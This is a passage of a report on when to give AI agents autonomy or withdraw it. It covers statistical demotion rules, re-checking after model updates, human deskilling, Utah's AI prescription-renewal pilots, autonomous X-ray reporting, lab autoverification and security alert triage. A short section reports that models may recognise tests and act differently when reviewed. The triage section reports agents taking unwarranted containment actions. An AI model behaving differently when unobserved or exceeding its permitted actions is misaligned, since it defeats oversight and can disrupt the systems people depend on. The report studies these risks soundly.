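Fast demotion still makes sense here because the company learns more in approval mode. Staff would see about 286 address changes every working day, nearly as many as they audit in a month. They would discover an unnecessary demotion within days, whereas the audits take more than three weeks on average to detect an agent that should have lost its autonomy. The true error rate after an alarm may also be much higher than 4%.

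The company can limit the disruption by demoting only part of a category, such as changes to foreign addresses. Waymo did something similar in 2026 when it stopped driverless freeway rides but kept its cars on city streets.

Moving a category back and forth is expensive, because approving all address changes is more than a full-time job and the company has to find the staff at short notice. If every false alarm keeps the category in approval mode for a month, a CUSUM threshold of 2 costs about $6,300 a year in false alarms, compared with about $500 for a threshold of 4. The lower threshold detects a real rise to 4% about 1.3 weeks sooner, which saves about $2,200 each time. It would be worth using only if the agent got that much worse about three times a year.

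The company can respond to a weak signal by auditing more cases. If the score reaches 2, staff could spend 30 hours over two days auditing 300 recent cases. This would usually show whether the error rate is nearer 1% or 4%.

After a demotion, the agent should have to qualify again before the company restores its autonomy in that category. If one good week were enough, an agent near the limit could gain and lose autonomy every few weeks. *The Digital Apprentice* demotes a skill when its correction rate passes a limit, so that ordinary variation doesn't move the skill up and down repeatedly. It requires new evidence and a new human authorisation before the skill can move up again.

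### What should reset the evidence

Audits are meant to detect changes that nobody announced. When the company itself changes something important, it shouldn't wait for an audit to raise an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* explains that guarantees from before such a change may no longer hold, and that the company may have to suspend them and establish new ones.

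| Change | What the company should do with the old evidence |
|---|---|
| New model version | Rerun old cases, then review new ones before restoring autonomy |
| New tool, such as access to payments | Start again for any action the tool makes possible |
| Changed instructions | Rerun old cases and inspect every decision that differs |
| Changed company policy | Discard old human decisions that the new policy would alter |
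| New mix of cases | Keep results for familiar kinds of request and collect new ones for the rest |

New model versions can be worse at some things even when they are better on average. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points. The newer model was reliably better on 11.3% of those questions but reliably worse on 8.3%. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels, they found no reliable changes, so noise doesn't explain the result. But they chose tests on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, and results on a simple task like an address change would probably vary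 less.

Some regressions affect only an answer's format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 when the scoring required exact compliance with instructions, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored surface formatting. An employee might not notice the difference in a reply to a customer, but a database that requires a postcode in a particular field could reject the update.

Going back to an older model can also make correct answers wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while downgrading lost 21.8% of the newer model's. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looks for signs that predict which correct answers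 an update will make wrong and finds none that work everywhere, so a company can't rely on checking only the cases that seem risky.

Providers may also change a model without telling customers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on a fixed version. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one tested in the company's safety evaluations.

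Two studies suggest that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found changes between June and August even under a fixed version name. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change.

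*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports weaker evidence from a small manual test of several Claude models. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that the provider changed the model without notice, but a model can also write different code each time by chance.

The company doesn't have to discard everything after an update. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each new version on a fixed set of old cases and a set of new ones, and measuring how often its decisions differ from the previous version's. People need to inspect the cases where they differ, because a difference isn't necessarily a mistake.

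Suppose the company reruns 1,000 old address changes for which it knows the correct answers. The old version got 10 wrong. The new version decides 15 cases differently, and staff find that it corrects nine old mistakes and makes six new ones. Its error rate on these cases is

(10 − 9 + 6) / 1,000 = 0.7%.

Staff had to inspect only 15 cases to calculate this. Some of those 15 may have nothing to do with the update, because models don't always give the same answer to the same case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites earlier tests in which the same version's answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The company should also run the old version twice, to see how many decisions change without an update.

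Old cases can't show how the new version handles new kinds of request, so the company should also return the category to approval mode for a few hundred fresh cases. That many address changes arrive in a day or two, but account closures would take months to reach the same number.

### Behaviour with and without review

A good record in approval mode predicts behaviour in autonomous mode only if the agent acts the same way in both. Research published in 2026 found that AI models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. If an agent can also tell when a person will check its proposal, it might take more care, or it might take less because it expects the person to catch its mistakes.

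The company can make the two modes look alike to the agent. The agent's instructions shouldn't mention approval, and the software should hold a proposed action without telling the agent that it is waiting for an employee. This may not hide the difference completely, because an action that waits for approval takes longer. Random audits avoid much of the problem because software selects the cases after the agent has acted. If the error rate is 1% in approval mode but 3% in the audits, with the same model and similar requests, the company should find out why before it trusts either figure.

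An agent may also behave differently in autonomous mode because nobody corrects a wrong address before the agent relies on it again, so its mistakes can spread. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that an error at one step of a medical encounter can affect care through later actions, and that an agent can reach a correct final answer through unsafe steps. They therefore suggest that a judge may need the record of the agent's actions as well as the conversation.

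Small error rates also add up. If an agent's mistakes are independent and it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a five-step request correctly only about 95% of the time.

Steps that are safe on their own can do harm together, even when the agent makes no mistake. A fraudster with a stolen password might ask the agent to change the delivery address, then ask where an order is, then report it missing and request a replacement. The agent could follow the rules for each category, and an auditor who saw only the address change would approve it. The company should audit some complete customer histories as well as single requests. It could also require approval for any refund or replacement within two weeks of an address change, even if the agent normally handles both without it.

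### Whether people can take the work back

Demoting an agent works only if employees can still do the work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes how more reliable systems erode the human skills that an organisation needs when those systems fail.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

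Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

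Critics have offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

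A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
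| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a statistically significant change, although the trial couldn't rule out a modest loss. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study rather than an established effect.

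The doctors in both studies still performed every colonoscopy, so neither study closely resembles full autonomy. A better comparison is a 2018 study, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, of a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) finds a faster effect in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI for mathematics or reading tasks did worse and gave up more easily once they lost access to it. These short experiments are weak evidence about employees with years of practice, but they are relevant to new staff who have never handled an address change.

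Demotion can be pointless if reviewers have lost their skills. The company assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors. Suppose that fell to 40% after a year without practice. If the agent got 4% of address changes wrong, reviewing them would prevent 96 errors a month, saving $9,600, but the reviews would cost $12,000. It would be better to stop the agent and have skilled people handle the requests from scratch, if the company still employed enough of them.

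Blind audits help prevent this because employees decide the cases themselves. If ten people share the 300 monthly audits, each handles 30 address changes a month. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and measuring people's performance separately with and without it.

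The company could also rehearse a demotion by returning address changes to approval mode for one day each quarter. Reviewing about 286 requests would take less than ten hours and cost about $570. The rehearsal would show whether the software holds the agent's actions for approval, whether enough staff are available to review them, and, with a few seeded checks, whether the staff still notice a wrong address.

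## Evidence from medicine

Utah's pilots of AI systems that renew prescriptions are the closest public example of a rule that grants AI autonomy based on its agreement with humans. The state has published a signed contract, some results and its correspondence with the state medical board, so outsiders can compare the rule with what happened.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain regulations for a company that wants to test an AI product. Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant, was the first company to use this for prescription renewals. For $4, its system can renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

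### The Doctronic contract

The rule is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name on the label and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

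Schedule B of the contract, which contains Doctronic's safety plan, divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is approval mode. Phases two and three are autonomous mode, with physicians auditing every case in phase two and only a sample in phase three.

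Schedule B counts the first 250 patients in the whole system, whichever drugs they take. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also describes a review of the first 250 patients. Some reports described a stricter rule. IT Brief UK reported that human review would end separately for each medication category, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines.

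The contract lists about 190 drugs in at least nine broad classes, so a review of 250 patients per class would cover at least 2,250 patients. Under the actual rule, phase one would include an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Even if every patient renewed three drugs, each drug would be renewed only about four times on average.

The list includes vitamin C and melatonin, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The phases don't require a minimum number of cases for each drug. The AI could therefore gain autonomy over flecainide through a good record on common blood pressure drugs, much as the customer-service agent could gain autonomy over account closures by handling addresses well.

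Schedule B lists "physician concordance rate" (the agreement rate) as a benchmark for phase one but sets no minimum. It also gives no rate below which physicians would resume reviewing every case, although the state can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic's monthly reports must give separate agreement rates for approved renewals and refusals, which is better than a single overall rate.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) makes phase two conditional on "consistent safety" in phase one, so officials can use their judgement and continue phase one after the 250th patient if the results worry them. But without a threshold fixed in advance, they could also decide that whatever rate they see is good enough.

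The office's director can amend the safety plan in writing, and some arrangements have changed since the signing. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety data first and economic and public health data later. Fierce Healthcare later reported that physicians would check 10% of cases in phase two. If that is accurate, the plan has become much looser, because Schedule B requires physicians to review every case from those 1,000 patients.

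### Numerical thresholds for Legion Health

Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, does set thresholds. It covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants, and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. The AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the agreement, physicians review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives the prescription, and the AI's decisions must match theirs more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the pharmacy receives the prescription, and the match rate must be above 99%. The state then moves to random monthly samples.

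These rules allow at most four disagreements in the first window and nine in the second. The higher agreement threshold in the second window makes sense because by then a mistake can reach the patient before a physician sees it.

Legion's narrower range of drugs also makes its agreement rate easier to interpret. However, Doctronic's list includes sertraline and several other SSRIs, so two Utah patients who take the same kind of antidepressant could get renewals under quite different standards of evidence, depending on which company they use.

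### Results of the Doctronic pilot

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28% and passed them to a physician, who agreed with that decision 69% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree |
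|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

The overall agreement rate of about 85% doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. Physicians considered the 87 refusals overly cautious, but these mostly meant a delay for patients and some extra work for physicians. The 65 renewals matter more, because an unsuitable renewal could leave someone on a drug that is harming them.

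A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, which raised the reported agreement to 97%. That figure is inflated because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. The remaining 3%, about 22 of the 720 renewals, are more informative because neither physician would approve them.

Many of the disagreements were about missing information. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains that physicians who did not approve a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The 91% is harder to interpret because the physicians judged the AI's recommendation from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem, the physician reading the answers might not learn about it either. The AI and the physician would then both approve the renewal, and the pilot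 would record a match.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they could see what the AI had recommended. A company in this position has an interest in high agreement, though that doesn't show that the reviewers were too generous.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because its physicians had found many of the AI's refusals overly cautious. This could help patients, but the existing 91% agreement rate would not cover the newly approved cases, which would be the kind the AI had previously refused as too doubtful.

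On October 22, 2026, the Utah public radio station KUER published figures for a longer period, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. Nonalgorithmic summarises them. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern.

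Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is less than 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results, probably because the two figures have different denominators. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a decision, for example because the drug was not on the list or the name on the bottle didn't match.

The 13 safety flags are also hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals physicians reviewed. If they reviewed all of the completed renewals, they flagged more than 2% of them, which alone would put the AI below Legion's 98% threshold. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but even if every harm had been discovered, 600 renewals without one would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.5%.

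At these volumes, the third phase would be a very weak check for unsafe renewals. Six hundred renewals in nine months is about 67 a month, so a monthly sample of 5% to 10% would contain three to seven cases. If 3% of renewals were unsafe, a sample of seven would include no unsafe ones 81% of the time. The sample would grow if more people used the service.

The pilot's phase in December 2026 is uncertain. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its January launch. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic described the later phases as part of the pilot's design and gave no date for a move to phase two. The number of requests doesn't show which phase the pilot is in, because Schedule B counts patients. If only patients who received a renewal count, 600 renewals at an average of 2.4 per patient would come to exactly 250 patients.

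The contract's original 12-month term would have ended in October 2026, counting from the last signature. The state may have extended it, since the contract allows one extension of up to 12 months and the service still appeared to be available in November.

### Two measures of a match in 500 visits

Before the pilot, Doctronic had no published agreement rate for renewals. Its proposal to the state relied on *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study by its own scientists that compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or phone visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

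The rate of agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. About 95 patients received a different diagnosis from the AI, but only four received a treatment plan that did not match. Some of this gap makes sense, because patients with different diagnoses may need the same treatment, such as rest and fluids for both a cold and mild flu. But a broad definition of a matching plan could also hide differences that matter, such as how soon the patient should see a doctor.

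Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* quotes the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, whereas The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) emphasises the agreement on diagnosis, which it gives as 80%. Either figure can be reasonable to use, depending on the AI's task. Agreement on the plan would matter most if the AI only had to suggest treatment for minor illnesses, but agreement on diagnosis would matter more if it had to decide who might have a serious disease.

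Experts reviewed cases in which the AI and the clinicians gave different diagnoses and judged that the AI performed better in 36.1% of them, so clinicians' mistakes probably caused some of the disagreements.

Neither match rate measures whether the AI can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe. Urgent-care patients have a new complaint to describe, but someone renewing a heart drug may feel fine and still need a blood test. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Legion's thresholds would only partly meet this objection. They too rely on cases collected after launch, but a physician sees the first 250 before they take effect.

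### The dispute over medical review

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner looks for side effects and new interactions, adjusts the dose and checks that the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

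The state refused the next day. It noted that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that reviewers used an established scoring procedure to rate the risk of each disagreement. At about the same time, the state reported that no case so far had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, although it has fixed blocks against dispensing controlled substances.

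The reply is a good answer for phase one, but the board's main argument applies to later phases. Once physicians stop seeing renewals in advance, safety depends on whether the AI's questions can replace a reassessment. Agreement in phase one is evidence of whether they can only if the physicians had enough information to notice what the AI missed.

The board may also be comparing the AI with better care than many patients get. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be safer than an ordinary renewal, even if it is less thorough than a visit. Testing this would require an error rate for ordinary renewals, which the pilot doesn't measure.

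Access to medical records is central to this disagreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require it in the Doctronic pilot, and weighs its advantages against the fact that clinicians often renew prescriptions with little information. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues object that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They point out that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not receive.

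This matters for several drugs on the list. Nonalgorithmic gives the examples of levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. Under the contract, the AI asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests. A patient may remember having a blood test without knowing that the result called for a lower dose.

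Jaiswal and colleagues also worry about who would be responsible for a mistake. When a physician renews a prescription, patients can identify a person with a licence and malpractice insurance. With an automated renewal, responsibility could fall on the developer, the state, the pharmacy or a physician who reviewed earlier cases. The contract preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration.

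The JAMA Health Forum commentary is more favourable and describes the pilot's safeguards as meaningful. It emphasises different parts of the design from the more critical article. Physician review and automatic escalation can stop many visible problems, but they are much less likely to stop a problem that never comes up in the conversation.

The dispute has led to more outside scrutiny. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board, and ten volunteer clinicians have begun to review Doctronic's results. In October, Utah launched further pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every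 case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*).

### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, software made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may do so only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal. It sends every other image to a radiologist.

The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* (2022) describes how a hospital introduces Oxipit's software. The hospital first audits its existing images, then uses the software under supervision, and only afterwards lets it send reports on its own. Each hospital therefore collects evidence from its own patients and equipment before granting the software autonomy. Oxipit reported no clinically relevant errors in its pilots, although that result depends on which errors it counted as relevant.

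Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the software independently in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They used X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, and three specialist chest radiologists established the correct answers. Of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, the AI correctly withheld 1,090 from automatic reporting, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays.

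The AI would have automatically reported only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the hospitals' X-rays. It would also have reported ten abnormal X-rays as normal, making 7.7% of its 130 automatic reports wrong. One of those ten X-rays showed a critical abnormality.

The 99.1% and the 7.7% are based on the same ten mistakes. A promotion rule needs to include the 7.7% as well, because it covers the cases no radiologist will see.

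*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings in a primary health care setting in Oulu, Finland* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) found a much lower error rate among automatic reports. Commercial software analysed 9,579 X-rays, correctly clearing 1,692 (17.7%) and wrongly clearing nine. The nine errors made up about 0.5% of the cleared images, and none involved a critical finding.

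Part of the difference probably comes from the patients. In the Danish hospitals, 72% of X-rays were abnormal, compared with about half in Finnish primary care, and the Finnish study counted only significant findings. But the Finnish researchers rechecked an image only when the AI called it normal and the original report did not, so when both missed an abnormality, the AI's answer was counted as correct. The Danish reports missed more than a quarter of abnormal X-rays, so shared misses could have a large effect on the Finnish results.

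An AI tool can miss findings as often as radiologists do and still miss more of the critical ones. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner and colleagues, 2024), researchers set a commercial AI tool to catch 87.2% of X-rays with notable findings, the same share as radiologists' reports. At that setting, the AI missed a critical finding in 2.2% of those X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. When the researchers set the tool to catch at least 95.4%, it missed critical findings no more often than the radiologists did.

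That extra caution reduces the work the software can take over. At a sensitivity of 98%, it could clear 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays, but at 99.9% only 24.5%. In primary care, where more patients are healthy, the same setting would remove more work and produce fewer wrong reports.

### Autoverification in clinical laboratories

Medical laboratories have a much longer history of letting software release test results. In autoverification, a computer checks each result against a set of rules and sends it to the patient's record without human review if it passes. Otherwise, it holds the result for a technologist.

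Suppose an analyser measures a high level of potassium in a blood sample. Before releasing the result, the software might check:

1. whether the analyser's latest quality-control tests were normal
2. whether the analyser reported an error or too little blood
3. whether red blood cells had burst in the tube, which releases potassium and raises the reading
4. whether the result was within the range that the analyser can measure
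5. whether it differed implausibly from the patient's previous result

Laboratories set these rules separately for each test. A laboratory can release potassium results automatically while a technologist still reviews drug levels, and a problem with one test doesn't require it to stop automatic release of the others. Each test is its own category, so software doesn't have to infer the category from a patient's message.

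*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) is probably the longest detailed record. Over 13 years, the laboratory raised the share of results it released automatically from 40% to 99.5%. The rate was 99.8% for the blood protein albumin. It was lowest for tests of some drugs, such as lithium and methotrexate, and of certain antibody fragments, mostly because staff had to dilute samples or enter results by hand.

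The 99.5% is the share of results that the software released, not the share that was correct or matched a technologist's decision. Over the years, the staff added rules for interference, contaminated samples and physically improbable values, rather than simply lowering a threshold to reach that figure. The software eventually released many critical results automatically too. When a patient's potassium is dangerously high, holding a sound result for review could delay urgent treatment.

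Three Canadian laboratory sites made a similar change in less time. In *Autoverification process improvement by Six Sigma approach*, Randell, Short and colleagues (2018) found that their old rules held too many results just for being outside the normal range. Sick people often have abnormal results, so an abnormal result was poor evidence of a laboratory error. The team replaced the normal range with limits that only the most extreme results exceeded, and added checks that the results from a sample were consistent with each other.

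The share of tests released automatically rose from below 80% to above 95%, and total review time fell to about a third. Manual review of the samples the software still held took almost three times as long. Fewer than 1% of samples held for extreme values or sudden changes needed correction. If each review cost $2, holding these samples would pay for itself only if each error found would have cost at least $200. Holding them is easy to justify when an error could lead to the wrong treatment.

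Randell and colleagues found no sign that quality had suffered, although errors are harder to find in released results than in held ones.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, also sets formal requirements for introducing and withdrawing this autonomy. The laboratory director must approve autoverification, and staff must validate the rules before use and test them again after changes that could affect them. Staff must also be able to suspend automatic release quickly if an analyser or the software develops a problem. A laboratory can test a rule by feeding in results just inside and just outside each limit, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

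A language-model agent is harder to test this way because a small change in wording can change its decision. The laboratory record therefore supports putting fixed checks around an agent more strongly than it supports trusting the agent's judgement. Krasowski and colleagues' rules caught rare samples in which albumin exceeded total protein, which is impossible because albumin is part of the total. The customer-service company could similarly hold any refund larger than the order's price, however often the agent had agreed with staff.

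## Evidence from security alert triage

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program reading stored passwords, matches a rule. Most alerts come from harmless activity. For example, the company's own weekly security scan triggers a rule meant to detect someone probing the network.

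Security analysts first sort alerts, a step called triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes how an analyst looks up what else happened around the same time, then either closes the alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. Analysts can face tens of thousands of alerts a day. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but if an analyst closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may ever look at it again.

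### Alert types and separate actions

Each alert usually includes the name of the rule that raised it, so software can sort alerts by type without interpreting a customer's message. Each type also requires different evidence. An analyst checks the sender, wording and links for a reported phishing email, and the user's normal location and devices for an unusual login. *CORTEX* (2025), a design for triage by several cooperating agents, therefore sets separate criteria for each type of alert. Microsoft's triage agent started with phishing emails, and a preview version now extends it to some identity and cloud alerts.

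Alert types can be very specific. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) found 4,002 types in six months of alerts at Sophos, a company that monitors its clients' networks. The best predictor of whether an analyst would investigate an alert was how often analysts had recently investigated the same type at the same client. This is good evidence for keeping a separate record for each category.

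Permission to close an alert shouldn't include permission to isolate a machine (cut it off from the network). Wrongly closing an alert can let an attack continue, while wrongly isolating a machine can shut down a server that customers depend on. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on simulated incidents. All of them identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. These models are about a year old, and their instructions listed every containment tool, which may have encouraged them to act. Even so, an agent can correctly identify an attack and still take containment actions it shouldn't.

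Some products grant the second permission narrowly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains threats without approval, but only high-confidence threats to user accounts.

### Six months of automatic closure at Sophos

The Sophos system is a conventional machine-learning model that learns from analysts' decisions. It estimates how likely an analyst is to investigate an alert and closes the alert if the probability is low enough. Over six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%.

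In their earlier tests, that rate is the share of alerts needing investigation that the system closed. If the live figure means the same thing, and 13.5% of alerts needed investigation, as in a six-month dataset from the company, the system would have wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts, or 0.3% of the 1.9 million it closed. In all but two cases, the same attack also set off other alerts that the system left open. In those two cases, analysts had mislabelled the alerts.

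To measure the system's mistakes, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, with an equal share from each type so that common types don't crowd out rare ones. If the customer-service company promoted order queries and small refunds as well as address changes, 300 audits chosen in proportion to volume would include about 32 small refunds, while equal sampling would include 100. The company would then have to weight each category's error rate by its volume to calculate an overall rate. Turcotte and colleagues publish only an overall rate, so a client can't tell which types of alert the system handles badly.

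### Results for four types of alert

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) report results separately for each type of alert. Their language-model agent follows written instructions, which software revises until the agent escalates every threat in a set of 100 earlier alerts. They then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each type from a large company's security centre, using the analysts' daily decisions as the correct answers. The table gives averages over three runs.

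| Alert type | Threats in the later set | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 66 | 0% | 34% |
| Suspicious program | 60 | 19% | 76% |
| Access to stored passwords | 19 | 0% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 98% |

The last row looks best, but it includes only five threats, and catching all five is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 45%. The researchers also favoured threats when choosing samples, so the results don't show how much work the agent would save on an ordinary day.

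Performance changed considerably over time. For alerts about access to stored passwords, the share of correct decisions fell from 90.7% in the earlier set to 53.7% in the later one. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that weren't in the earlier set, such as new security tools. The agent closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones.

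This failure mostly wasted staff time. A rival method's failure on suspicious programs was more dangerous. It caught 99% of the threats in the earlier set but only 58% in the later one. A security centre that had given it more autonomy based on its earlier results would have missed about two in five of the later threats.

### Agents that search for their own evidence

Tsegai and colleagues gave agents 1,247 alerts recorded during a four-day simulated attack on a test network. The attack caused 225 of the alerts. The agents had to search the surrounding records themselves, and they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising their reasoning they used. An agent that missed 40.4% and raised no false alarms would still classify 92.7% of all the alerts correctly.

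Many of the mistakes came from treating an empty search as evidence of safety. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more mistakes. In one approach, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposed a decision, another challenged it and a third decided. The system required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, and about a dozen of the roughly 230 alerts it escalated were harmless.

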